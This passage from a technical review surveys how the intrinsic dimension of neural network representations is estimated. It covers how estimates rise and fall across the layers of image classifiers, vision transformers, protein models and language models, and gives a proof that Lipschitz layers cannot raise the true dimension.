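For $k=128$ this is $10{,}000/128$, or about 78 nouns. The switch is complete at about 156 nouns, when each has 64 passages. Between these two numbers, the estimate mixes the two quantities. With 100 nouns, for example, each noun has 100 passages, so a point shares its noun with only 99 others. Its 64th neighbour can be one of them, but its 128th cannot.

In all eight models, the switch occurred where the formula predicts. It also appeared with the Levina-Bickel estimator and with a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against $k/m$, the curves for all six scales fell onto one line, with no fitted parameters.

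Below the switch, sets with fewer nouns had a higher dimension. Osman and colleagues suggest that with more passages per noun, the estimate reflects more of the ways context changes a word. Boundary bias may also contribute. With a single noun, 128 neighbours are about 1% of its points, but with 50 nouns they are 64% of each noun's 200 points, which means many more neighbourhoods reach the edge of the cluster. Above the switch, sets with more nouns had a higher dimension, until the estimates levelled off. At $k=512$, the results for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were nearly identical.

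This accounts for the reversal. In the first comparison, each noun had about four passages on average and each preposition more than 230. At $k=128$, the estimate for nouns therefore reflected how different nouns were arranged, while the estimate for prepositions mostly reflected variation within single words. In the matched comparison, both estimates reflected variation within single words. The matched result means that context changes the representation of a single preposition in more ways than that of a single noun, but it doesn't establish which class has the higher dimension as a whole.

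Osman and colleagues tested their assumption by counting how many of each point's $m-1$ nearest neighbours ended in the same word. The share was close to 100% in the early and middle layers but dropped to 20–40% in the final layers for the sets with the most nouns. Sets near the switch also had a second, sharp peak in dimension in the late layers, which the researchers consider an artefact of the change from one kind of neighbourhood to the other. The main peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch and at every scale, so the choice of final words does not explain it.

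Ordinary text is harder to classify because word frequencies vary widely. About one English word in twenty is "the", so if 10,000 passages are cut off at random places, about 500 will end in "the", while many other words will end only one passage. At $k=128$, a single estimate therefore combines variation within common words with differences between rare ones. Image categories of unequal size can cause the same mixture.

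### What to report

A report of a measurement should state:

- which vectors form the sample, how many there are, and how many share a final word or an image category;
- the estimator, including which version of TwoNN or of the Levina-Bickel formula, and the software;
- the ranks of both neighbours used by GRIDE, since "$k=32$" means the 32nd and 64th for Cheng and colleagues but the 16th and 32nd for Osman and colleagues;
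- the estimates over a range of scales for each layer, and the rule for choosing one of them;
- whether the layers or conditions under comparison had the same sample size and neighbour ranks;
- how the error bars were calculated, and whether the samples behind them overlapped;
- for any estimate above about 20, what the same procedure gives for artificial data of known dimension.

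## Dimension profiles in image networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured intrinsic dimension layer by layer in 14 convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier in the 2010s. In most of them, the estimated dimension rose over the early layers, peaked and then fell towards the output. Later studies found the same shape in many other image networks, although the height and position of the peak vary with the images and the estimator.

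### The profile in convolutional networks

The 14 networks were AlexNet (from 2012), eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and five versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers. All were trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Ansuini and colleagues took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, five of which are dog breeds. They ran TwoNN on random subsets of 450 images from one category at a time, then averaged the estimates over the seven categories.

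For VGG and ResNet, the average estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. It then fell, often to around ten at the output. The rising parts of the curves largely overlapped when plotted against relative depth, even though the deepest network had 14 times as many layers as the shallowest. In VGG-16, the estimate kept growing after the layers had begun to shrink, so the rise does not simply follow layer width.

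There were two exceptions. AlexNet had a less pronounced rise, and a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had none.

Ansuini and colleagues argue that the output needs about ten dimensions because ten yes-or-no coordinates can label $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ categories. This bound applies only if each coordinate takes two values, since a single coordinate can separate any number of categories by spacing them along a line. Each sample also came from a single category, so the number of categories does not limit the sample's dimension. The match with ten may be a coincidence.

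The height of the peak is much less certain than its existence, because nearest-neighbour estimates are too low when the dimension is high, and 450 points is a very small sample.

In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) measured the intrinsic dimension of representations in four pretrained convolutional networks, using estimators designed to reduce this bias. They adapted DANCo, which matches distances and angles to simulated samples. The estimates again rose and then fell across layers, as did those from TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator, but two versions of the adapted method differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the peak.

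The version with the lower estimates fits both the average angle and the spread of the angles, while the other fits only the spread. The average angle can mislead when some points lie much farther from the centre of the data than others, as happens with images that differ in contrast. In a test on artificial data of this kind with 70 dimensions, ignoring the average angle raised the estimate from 22.8 to 66.7. If the higher estimates are also more accurate for the networks, the peak exceeds 200 dimensions in at least one of them.

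### Networks before training

Ansuini and colleagues also measured an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. Its profile was low and nearly flat. The trained network had much higher estimates in the middle layers and a lower one in the last hidden layer. They explain the flat profile by treating each random layer as a rotation, which preserves distances and therefore the low estimate for the pixels.

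Other untrained networks do not have flat profiles. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* followed ResNet-152 through training, using GRIDE on 90,000 ImageNet images. Before training, the estimated dimension fell with depth from 45 to 18. The rise and fall appeared within the first 8 to 13 of 90 passes through the training images. Over most of the remaining training, the estimates gradually fell in the later layers and stayed about the same in the early layers.

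In a smaller, untrained ResNet, Recanatesi and colleagues found that dimension estimates from nearest-neighbour distances rose almost steadily with depth, while estimates from longer distances rose and then fell. An untrained network is therefore a useful control only if it has the same architecture as the trained one and the study uses the same images and estimator for both.

### Brightness and the early rise

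Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the estimate starts low because simple properties such as brightness and contrast dominate the distances between photographs. Large differences in brightness stretch the data along one direction and hide the others, just as the kilometre-long ribbon's length hid its width. If the early layers reduce these differences, the hidden directions begin to affect the distances between neighbours, and the estimate rises.

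They tested this idea on MNIST by adding a random amount of brightness to each image:

$$x_i^\star = x_i + \lambda\,\xi_i\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

Here $x_i$ lists the pixels of image $i$, $\xi_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 100. Each image gets its own offset, applied equally to all its pixels. The offsets reduced the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and its profile now rose before it fell.

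Adding the largest offset, 100, to each of an image's 784 pixels moves the image by $100 \times \sqrt{784} = 2{,}800$. If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, two digits typically lie only about 10 apart. An image's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly images of similar brightness, and the data look almost like a line.

The offset adds a way for the images to vary, so it should raise the true dimension by about one. The estimate instead falls by ten, an error caused by stretching, and much of its rise inside the network is probably a recovery from that error.

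The experiment shows that stretching can cause a rise, but it doesn't show how much of the rise stretching causes in ordinary photographs, whose brightness varies far less relative to their content. Ansuini and colleagues also trained the network for 5,000 passes on the altered images and 200 on the originals, and the longer training may have affected its later layers. A more direct test would be to equalise the brightness and contrast of ImageNet photographs and check whether the early rise shrinks.

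Schulte and Rügamer describe the rise in terms of neighbour distances. In four convolutional networks, the average distances to the first five neighbours grew or shrank by similar amounts from one layer to the next. The estimated dimension depends on the ratio of the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours, so doubling both distances would leave it unchanged. But if they grow from 1.0 and 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.1, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, which roughly doubles the estimate.

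This explains how changes in the distances raise the estimated dimension, but not why the distances change. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that in most networks the true dimension cannot rise with depth, which fits the view that the input estimate is too low.

### Local and global estimates

Recanatesi and colleagues studied two smaller networks, one trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated local dimension from nearest-neighbour distances and global dimension with the geodesic method. In both trained networks, the two estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The estimates were on the order of ten, in layers with up to 25,088 units.

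In the ResNet, training raised the global estimates in every layer. It also slightly raised the local estimates in the early layers, but greatly lowered them in the final ones. After training, the local and global estimates were nearly equal. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the untrained ResNet mainly picks up local features, and that training makes this information visible at larger distances.

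They also compared the steps within a layer. A layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then usually applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU multiplied the estimated dimension by $1.16 \pm 0.19$ on average. This range includes 1, so ReLU may not increase the dimension in every layer. Most of the reduction in dimension came from the weight matrices, although early convolutional layers tended to increase it.

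Doubling the units in each layer of the clothing network raised its accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but barely changed the dimension estimates. Training the ResNet on 100 categories instead of 10 did not raise them much either. Recanatesi and colleagues conclude that the dimension depends on the demands of the task and on training's tendency to remove unused directions.

### How gradient noise can remove directions

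Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each weight update from a small random batch of images, so the update differs randomly from the one the whole training set would give. Recanatesi and colleagues model this difference as noise in the weights and work out its average effect.

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Image $\mu$ produces the hidden activations $h_\mu$, and a matrix of output weights $W$ turns them into $c$ scores, $W h_\mu$. Training minimizes the squared difference between these scores and the correct ones, $y_\mu$:

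$$L = \sum_\mu \lVert y_\mu - W h_\mu \rVert^2$$

Now add noise $\sigma \Xi_\mu$ to the output weights, where the entries of $\Xi_\mu$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The error for one image becomes

$$\lVert y - Wh - \sigma\Xi h\rVert^2 = \lVert y - Wh\rVert^2 - 2\sigma\,(y - Wh)\cdot \Xi h + \sigma^2 \lVert \Xi h\rVert^2$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, each entry of $\Xi h$ is a sum of the activations multiplied by independent noise, so its variance is the sum of their squares, $\lVert h\rVert^2$. There are $c$ such entries, one per score. The average loss is therefore

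$$\langle L \rangle = \sum_\mu \lVert y_\mu - W h_\mu\rVert^2 + c\,\sigma^2 \sum_\mu \lVert h_\mu\rVert^2$$

(Recanatesi and colleagues omit the constant $c$, which does not affect the argument.) On average, the noise penalizes large activations.

The penalty on $\lVert h\rVert^2$ lowers the dimension by shrinking the part of the activations that does not affect the scores. This part, $h_\perp$, satisfies $W h_\perp = 0$ and is perpendicular to the part that does affect them, $h_\parallel$, so $\lVert h\rVert^2 = \lVert h_\parallel\rVert^2 + \lVert h_\perp\rVert^2$. Reducing $h_\perp$ to zero therefore lowers the penalty without changing any score.

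Suppose a network has two hidden units and a single score equal to $h_1 + h_2$. The activations $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give a score of 4, but the squares of their entries add to 10 and 8. The penalty favours $(2, 2)$, which has no component along the unused direction $(1, -1)$. With 200 hidden units and 10 scores, at least 190 independent directions have no effect on the scores.

If the activations could take any values, the best choice for each image would be

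$$h^* = (W^\top W + c\,\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, W^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is always a combination of the rows of $W$, so all the representations would lie in a flat space of at most $c$ dimensions. In practice, the first layer's weights limit which activations are possible. Recanatesi and colleagues show that, without ReLU, the best first-layer weights still make $h_\perp$ zero for every image. With ReLU, activations cannot be negative, so the network may have to keep some of $h_\perp$, and the dimension can be higher.

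The argument explains the later fall better than the early rise. Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the rise to the first term of the loss, since some categories are easier to separate in more dimensions, but they do not derive where in the network the rise should happen. In a deep network without ReLU, the same penalty at each layer would tend to remove unused directions throughout, leaving no peak. Their noise model is also simplified, because real gradient noise is correlated between weights and disappears if the network fits every training image exactly.

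The predicted link between noise and compression was tested on a seven-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer, trained on images of clothing. Adding noise to the weights during training made the dimension fall more sharply with depth. Smaller batches, which make the gradients noisier, had a similar effect. These results support the link, but not the claim that gradient noise is the main cause of the fall in dimension in large classifiers.

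### Medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, compared networks trained on four natural and seven medical image sets. They trained six VGG and ResNet networks on each set to distinguish two categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. They then applied the Levina-Bickel estimator, with 20 neighbours, to the 1,750 training images. The table gives averages over the six networks.

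| Images | Peak estimate | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-ray | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-ray | 26 | 0.65 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and muscle X-ray | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

Intrinsic dimension peaked at an average relative depth of 0.57 for natural images and 0.35 for medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract in earlier layers.

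The individual results make this explanation doubtful. ImageNet peaks at the same depth as three of the medical sets, and without the prostate scans the medical average is also 0.40. The other three natural sets contain pictures 28 or 32 pixels wide, which the researchers enlarged to 224. Enlarging a picture spreads each detail over more pixels, so a network may need more layers to combine them. Shrinking the medical images to 32 pixels and enlarging them again would show whether resolution explains the difference.

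Across the 11 datasets, the peak dimension was roughly double the estimated dimension of the pixels, and the two were correlated at 0.89. Konz and Mazurowski interpret the peak as the point where the network has separated useful features from irrelevant ones but not yet discarded any. If the true dimension cannot rise with depth, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The hidden directions in the brightness experiment suggest that the estimate for the pixels may be too low.

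The ImageNet peak of 39 is also far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found. The studies used different estimators, training and images, any of which could contribute to the gap. Konz and Mazurowski also found that the average peak for natural images fell from 29 to 22 when they used 500 images instead of 1,750. They used the same images for training and measurement, so this drop could come from either the networks or the estimator.

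### Vision transformers and newer models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch its own vector, as a language model gives each token a vector. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the intrinsic dimension of the class token over 5,000 ImageNet images in a standard vision transformer and two DINOv3 models, which learn from unlabeled images. The estimates rose in the early layers, as in convolutional networks.

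Before the first layer, however, the class token is the same for every image, so the sample has no variation. Part of the early rise in dimension may therefore only reflect information about the image reaching the token. Averaging over the patches avoids this problem.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* that the intrinsic dimension of class tokens rises and then falls across the layers of DINOv2 and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They detect AI-generated images by measuring how much blurring an image changes its representation, which works better at layer 13 of CLIP than at the output. They suggest that the middle layers keep more varied features, but they chose the layer for its detection performance rather than its dimension.

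The same shape also appears in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that work in parallel to move information between patches. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) ran 80,000 ImageNet images through five large vision transformers, some trained with labels or captions and others on images alone. The TwoNN estimates for the heads generally rose in the first half of each network and fell towards the last few layers, so a network can have this profile without learning to classify.

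*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) measures how many directions a representation moves in when the image is slightly altered, which does not depend on neighbouring images. Across the layers of a vision transformer, this measure followed a similar pattern to the TwoNN and Levina-Bickel estimates for 5,000 ImageNet images. The agreement suggests that the profile is not just a side effect of how densely the images are sampled.

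The peak can also be the most useful part of the network for unfamiliar images. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*, Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) turned series of measurements, such as heart recordings, into greyscale images and ran them through CLIP, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They averaged the vectors at each layer and trained a simple classifier on the result. The classifier worked best between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, at layers with the highest or second-highest TwoNN estimate. Across layers, the correlation between dimension and accuracy averaged 0.70 for the three models. The later layers may discard details that matter little in photographs but help distinguish heart recordings.

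## Dimension profiles in transformers

Most large transformers learn without category labels, by predicting missing or upcoming parts of their input, such as the next word of a text. The estimated dimension of their representations usually rises to a peak and then falls across layers, as in image classifiers, but a second peak or a final rise often follows.

### Why transformer layers are easier to compare

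A convolutional network changes width from layer to layer. Valeriani and colleagues give a range of about ten thousand to a million units for ImageNet classifiers. A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same structure, and each block returns a vector as wide as the one it received, because it only adds to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector as it enters a block. The attention step adds $a_\ell$, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called the MLP adds $m_\ell$, which it computes separately for each token. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) point out in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* that the stream's constant width makes comparisons between layers more reliable.

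A layer's width limits its estimated dimension when the layer is too narrow, but extra width has little effect. Valeriani and colleagues show this with a convolutional network whose first block has 16 channels and whose later blocks have 128 to 512. When they averaged each channel over the whole image, leaving one coordinate per channel, the estimates dropped most in the early layers. Points with 16 coordinates cannot have more than 16 dimensions, so part of a rise in estimated dimension across such a network may come from its design. In a transformer with 4,096 coordinates in every block, the estimates are far below the limit set by width.

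### Protein and image transformers

Valeriani and colleagues studied ESM-2 models, which are trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT models, which are trained to predict the pixels of an image one after another. They represented each of 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images as one averaged vector, then ran TwoNN on random quarters of these two samples. At that size, the estimates depended little on scale.

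| Model | Parameters | Width | Peak estimate | Low point after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 480 | 20 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 1,280 | 25 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 2,560 | 32 | 5–7 |
| Image GPT | 76 million | 512 | 25 | none |
| Image GPT | 455 million | 1,024 | 28 | 22 |
| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 1,536 | 32 | 22 |

In ESM-2, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaks within the first third of the network, then drops to a plateau that lasts for more than half the layers. In the last layers it rises back to roughly its starting value. The same three phases appear in four other protein models trained on different databases.

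The dimension profile of the smallest Image GPT has a single hump. In the two larger models, the estimated dimension falls to 22 at a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.4, rises gradually to a second, shallower peak near the end, and then returns close to its starting value.

The peak in intrinsic dimension grows with model size in both families, but the effect of size is clear only for the three ESM-2 models, which all received the same proteins. The Image GPT models received images 32, 48 and 64 pixels wide, with the largest images going to the largest model, so the extra detail may account for some of the growth.

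The plateau in ESM-2 does not grow with model size. Earlier work estimated 6 to 12 dimensions by comparing protein sequences directly, without a network. Valeriani and colleagues take this as a sign that the plateau reflects how much proteins vary through evolution. The agreement is loose, since the plateau's range overlaps the earlier estimate only between 6 and 7.

They also measured what share of a point's nearest neighbours stay the same from one block to the next. In ESM-2, only about half did over the first 40% of the layers, but more than 90% did on the plateau of the larger models. In Image GPT, the share rose from about 70% around the first peak to about 90% afterwards. This measure ignores the distance ratios that TwoNN uses, so it gives partly independent evidence that the network changes its behaviour after the peak. (The low stretches are also where neighbours most often share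 a protein superfamily or image category.)

### Language models

Cheng and colleagues measured five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. Each has 32 layers of 4,096 units. They applied GRIDE to the last-token representations of 20-token passages, using five samples of 10,000 passages from each of three text collections.

All estimates were on the order of 10. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. OPT is the only one of the five that adds a position vector to each token at the start instead of encoding position inside the attention step, but one model is not enough evidence to tell whether this delays the peak. All five models also had a second peak near the end. It was smaller than the main peak in every model except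 OLMo, where the two were equally high.

The main peak appeared at nearly the same layer for all three text collections, although it was lower for novels than for Wikipedia or the Pile. Extending the passages to 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* repeated the measurement with 100-word Wikipedia passages and TwoNN. Three of its six models were new: Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six, so the peak does not depend on GRIDE or on short passages.

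The late peak was less consistent. It appeared in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen, but not in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, where Cheng and colleagues had seen it, so passage length, scale or estimator must affect it. Osman and colleagues had also found a sharp late peak that appeared or disappeared depending on how many passages shared a final word. A late peak in a single measurement is therefore weak evidence about the model.

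Even the main peak requires varied text. In the same study, the estimate generally declined with depth for short sentences built from one template, such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold". The researchers suggest that differences in the sentences' final words shaped this trend.

### Model size and choice of text

Cheng and colleagues found similar profiles for Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The peak grew with model size, much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion.

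Smaller models show almost no growth. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* compared two sizes from each of three families, using Wikipedia text.

| Family | Width, smaller and larger model | Peak TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 and 1,600 | 19.2 and 20.2 |
| OPT | 768 and 2,048 | 19.5 and 20.9 |
| Pythia | 768 and 2,048 | 21.7 and 22.1 |

The estimates peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the final layers. With the Levina-Bickel estimator, the peaks were 23 to 30 and the final values 11 to 17. Each sample held only about 1,800 vectors, taken from every position in the passages. Estimates from so few vectors are biased downward, which could hide some growth with model size. They also describe individual tokens rather than whole passages, and the dimensions of the two need not change with model size in the same way.

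Text can affect the estimated dimension more than model size does. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to four sizes of GPT-2. For a given text collection, the estimates were stable across sizes. They were highest for OpenWebText, a varied collection of web pages, lower for Wikipedia, and lowest for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. A difference in peak height between two studies may therefore be due more to their texts than to their models.

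### The shuffled-text control

To test whether the peak depends on meaningful text, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each collection and cut the result into new 20-token passages. This keeps the frequency of every word but removes grammar, meaning and any common topic within a passage. The estimated dimension then stayed low in all layers, with a much smaller main peak.

Shuffling leaves the mix of final words almost unchanged, because both the intact and the shuffled passages end at arbitrary places. So the drop can't come from the effect Osman and colleagues found when they varied the number of distinct final words.

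The choice of scale is a more serious concern, because $k$ often differed between intact and shuffled text. But for novels, Cheng and colleagues used the same $k$ for both, 16 with OPT and 32 with Pythia. The intact text still had a clearly higher peak in both models, which a change of scale cannot explain.

Untrained models had no peak on ordinary text either. The peak requires both a trained network and coherent input, so neither the architecture nor word frequencies alone can explain it. The shuffling control applies only to samples of last tokens, because shuffling raises the dimension estimate when the sample consists of all the tokens of one text.

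Full shuffling destroys grammar, topic and common word pairs together, so it also can't show which property of coherent text matters. Shuffling only within passages would keep the topic, and shuffling whole phrases would keep many of the word pairs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension in two such models, with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 token vectors from held-out text.

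Both profiles showed the usual rise and fall. In the smaller model, the estimated dimension rose from 2.1 after the first of 12 blocks to 14.1 after the seventh, then fell to 10.0. In the larger model, it rose from 2.1 to 15.0 after the ninth of 16 blocks, then fell to 10.4. Both peaks were just past the middle of the network, later than in most of the models Cheng and colleagues measured.

Before the first block, TwoNN gave a value of about 0.2, which Wang and colleagues disregard because repeated tokens still have identical vectors there. Repeated words probably still distort the estimate after the first block. If a word occurs exactly twice in the sample, its two vectors are still close together and are each other's nearest neighbours, but the second neighbour of each is a different word much farther away. The large ratio between these distances lowers the estimate. Part of the early rise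 in estimated dimension may therefore come from these pairs moving apart as context changes them. Repeating the measurement on a sample with no repeated words would show how much.

Wang and colleagues used the profile to design a new model. They gave the low-dimensional early layers more but smaller experts and the later layers fewer but larger ones, with nearly the same computing resources per layer. Over three training runs, the smaller version averaged 52.0% on nine language tests and the larger version 56.9%, compared with 51.4% and 56.0% for the best uniform designs. These gains are modest but larger than the variation between runs. They support this allocation of capacity but don't show that it works because of dimension.

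### How the profile forms during training

In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the early peak formed first. It was in place by 10,000 training steps, when the rest of the curve still resembled that of the untrained network. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the plateau dropped sharply and the last layers began to rise towards the starting value. From then until training ended at 500,000 steps, the peak rose slightly and the plateau fell a little further.

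The largest Image GPT began with a flat profile. The first peak developed early in training. Later, the minimum deepened and the second peak appeared. In both models, the expansion came before most of the compression.

Wang and colleagues followed a separate 8-billion-parameter model through the early part of training. The table gives the estimates after five of its 16 blocks.

| Block | 2,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 16,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
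|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The hump was already there after 2,000 steps. From 4,000 steps on, the estimates fell in the tenth and later blocks but kept growing in the first few.

In Pythia, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that the estimates grew in every layer over 143,000 training steps and that the peak became more pronounced. Some of the earliest estimates used a smaller $k$, so the amount of growth is uncertain. The studies also differ in sample, estimator and length of training. In all of them, training creates the hump, but the results differ on whether the later layers then lose dimensions.

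### Prompts, tuning and reasoning

The later part of a profile also depends on the prompt. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) examined the last prompt token in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters as they answered multiple-choice questions. Profiles for prompts with and without worked examples were nearly the same in the early layers but diverged from the middle of the network onwards. The dimension ended lowest where the representations clustered most clearly by answer letter; predicting one of four letters requires few other distinctions at that position.

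Joshi and colleagues tested 28 open models, also on multiple-choice questions, and estimated dimensions between about 5 and 37. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs, the $m_\ell$ in the formula above, but the dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and often in one direction. Cheng and colleagues had found a clear hump in the residual stream, so the choice of prompts probably affects the profile. If every prompt ends with the same template, the early rise may only reflect information about the question reaching the last token, as with the class token in vision transformers. Later layers also add their outputs to everything already in the stream, so a brief rise in the dimension of $m_\ell$ may barely affect the dimension of the sum.

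Worked examples lowered the dimension of the final layer in this study. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, found that prompts with examples still gave consistently higher dimension estimates than fine-tuning the model on the task. Both results are consistent with examples narrowing the model's representations, but less than fine-tuning does.

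Yin and colleagues found that estimated intrinsic dimension grew during instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions and found that a linear measure of rank was lower in seven of the tuned versions. These findings are compatible because points can fit into fewer linear directions while varying in more ways within them.

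Ma and colleagues studied several models, including three versions of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In all their models, the estimated intrinsic dimension of successive states during an answer fell with depth, with no peak in the middle layers. They took the ordinary mean of the local estimates, so a few very large values in the early layers could hide a peak. The lack of a peak may also come from the sample, since ordinary models showed the same decline.

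### What depends on the training objective

The most common pattern is for intrinsic dimension to rise to a peak in the first two thirds of the network and then fall. It appears in models of proteins, images and text, provided the sample contains many varied inputs. Profiles differ more in the final layers. In ESM-2, the dimension rises again, which Valeriani and colleagues attribute to the model's training objective.

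To see why, consider the averaged vectors at both ends of the model. Let $p_a$ be the share of amino acid $a$ in a protein and $e_a$ the vector that represents it before the first block. At the output, the model has to name the amino acid at every position. Where that amino acid is visible in the input, copying it is usually the best answer. If the final vectors for amino acid $a$ therefore lie close to some common vector $u_a$, the two averages are

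$$\bar h_{\text{in}} = \sum_a p_a\, e_a, \qquad \bar h_{\text{out}} \approx \sum_a p_a\, u_a$$

(In models that add position vectors, these contribute a part that depends only on the protein's length.) Both averages depend on the same 20 shares, only 19 of which can vary independently because they sum to 1. The two sets of averages should therefore have about the same dimension, even if the vectors $e_a$ and $u_a$ are quite different.

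Averaging over positions can cancel details that remain in the individual position vectors, so the low plateau in between does not mean that the model has lost information about the sequence.

Image GPT predicts the next pixel instead of a hidden one, but a similar argument applies. Over a whole image, the pixels it has to predict are the same as those it receives, apart from the first. Its predictions are uncertain, so the intrinsic dimensions of the first and last layers should match less closely.

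The argument fails for the last token of a text. There the model has to predict the word that would come next, and its prediction is usually spread over many candidates in a way that depends on the whole passage. The dimension of these predictions therefore need not match that of the final words' starting vectors. There is even less reason to expect an image classifier to return to its starting dimension, because its output only has to identify a category.

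No experiment has yet isolated the effect of the training objective, since ESM-2 and Image GPT also differ in their data. A direct test would be to train one architecture twice on the same proteins, once to fill in hidden amino acids and once to predict only a property such as the protein's family. If the objective causes the final rise in intrinsic dimension, only the first model should show it.

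## Whether the true dimension can rise with depth

In most trained networks, the estimated dimension rises over the early layers before it falls. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise, because a layer that stretches distances by a limited factor can preserve or reduce the dimension of its input but cannot increase it. Their proof does not cover every kind of sample that researchers measure, and it does not explain why the estimates rise.

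### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A Lipschitz map is a function that stretches the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor $L$. If $L = 3$, all points within 0.01 of $x$ land within 0.03 of $f(x)$. In general, $f$ sends the ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$ into the ball of radius $r$ around $f(x)$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the representations before the layer and $\nu$ their distribution after it. The second ball must hold at least as much probability as the first:

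$$\nu\big(B(f(x), r)\big) \;\ge\; \mu\big(B(x, r/L)\big)$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\log r$. For a radius below 1 this is negative, so the inequality turns around:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),r))}{\log r} \;\le\; \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r/L))}{\log (r/L) + \log L}$$

As $r$ shrinks, $\log(r/L)$ goes to minus infinity and the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible. The left side tends to the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side to the pointwise dimension before it. The dimension after the layer is therefore at most the dimension before it, although stretching can change the constant in front of $r^d$.

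Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the true dimension stays level or falls with depth. The same holds for the Hausdorff dimension, which is a classic result of fractal geometry. A layer that ignores one coordinate can flatten a solid block into a sheet, lowering the dimension from 3 to 2. If a layer has an inverse that is also Lipschitz, the argument applies to the inverse too, so the dimension stays the same.

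Continuity alone does not prevent the dimension from rising. A continuous curve can fill a whole square, which takes the dimension from 1 to 2, but only by stretching the distance between points by ever larger factors as the points get closer together.

### Which networks meet the condition

Most parts of a network are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, pooling, normalization, residual additions, and activation functions such as ReLU. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz. Its factor $L$ may be very large, but the proof only requires it to be finite.

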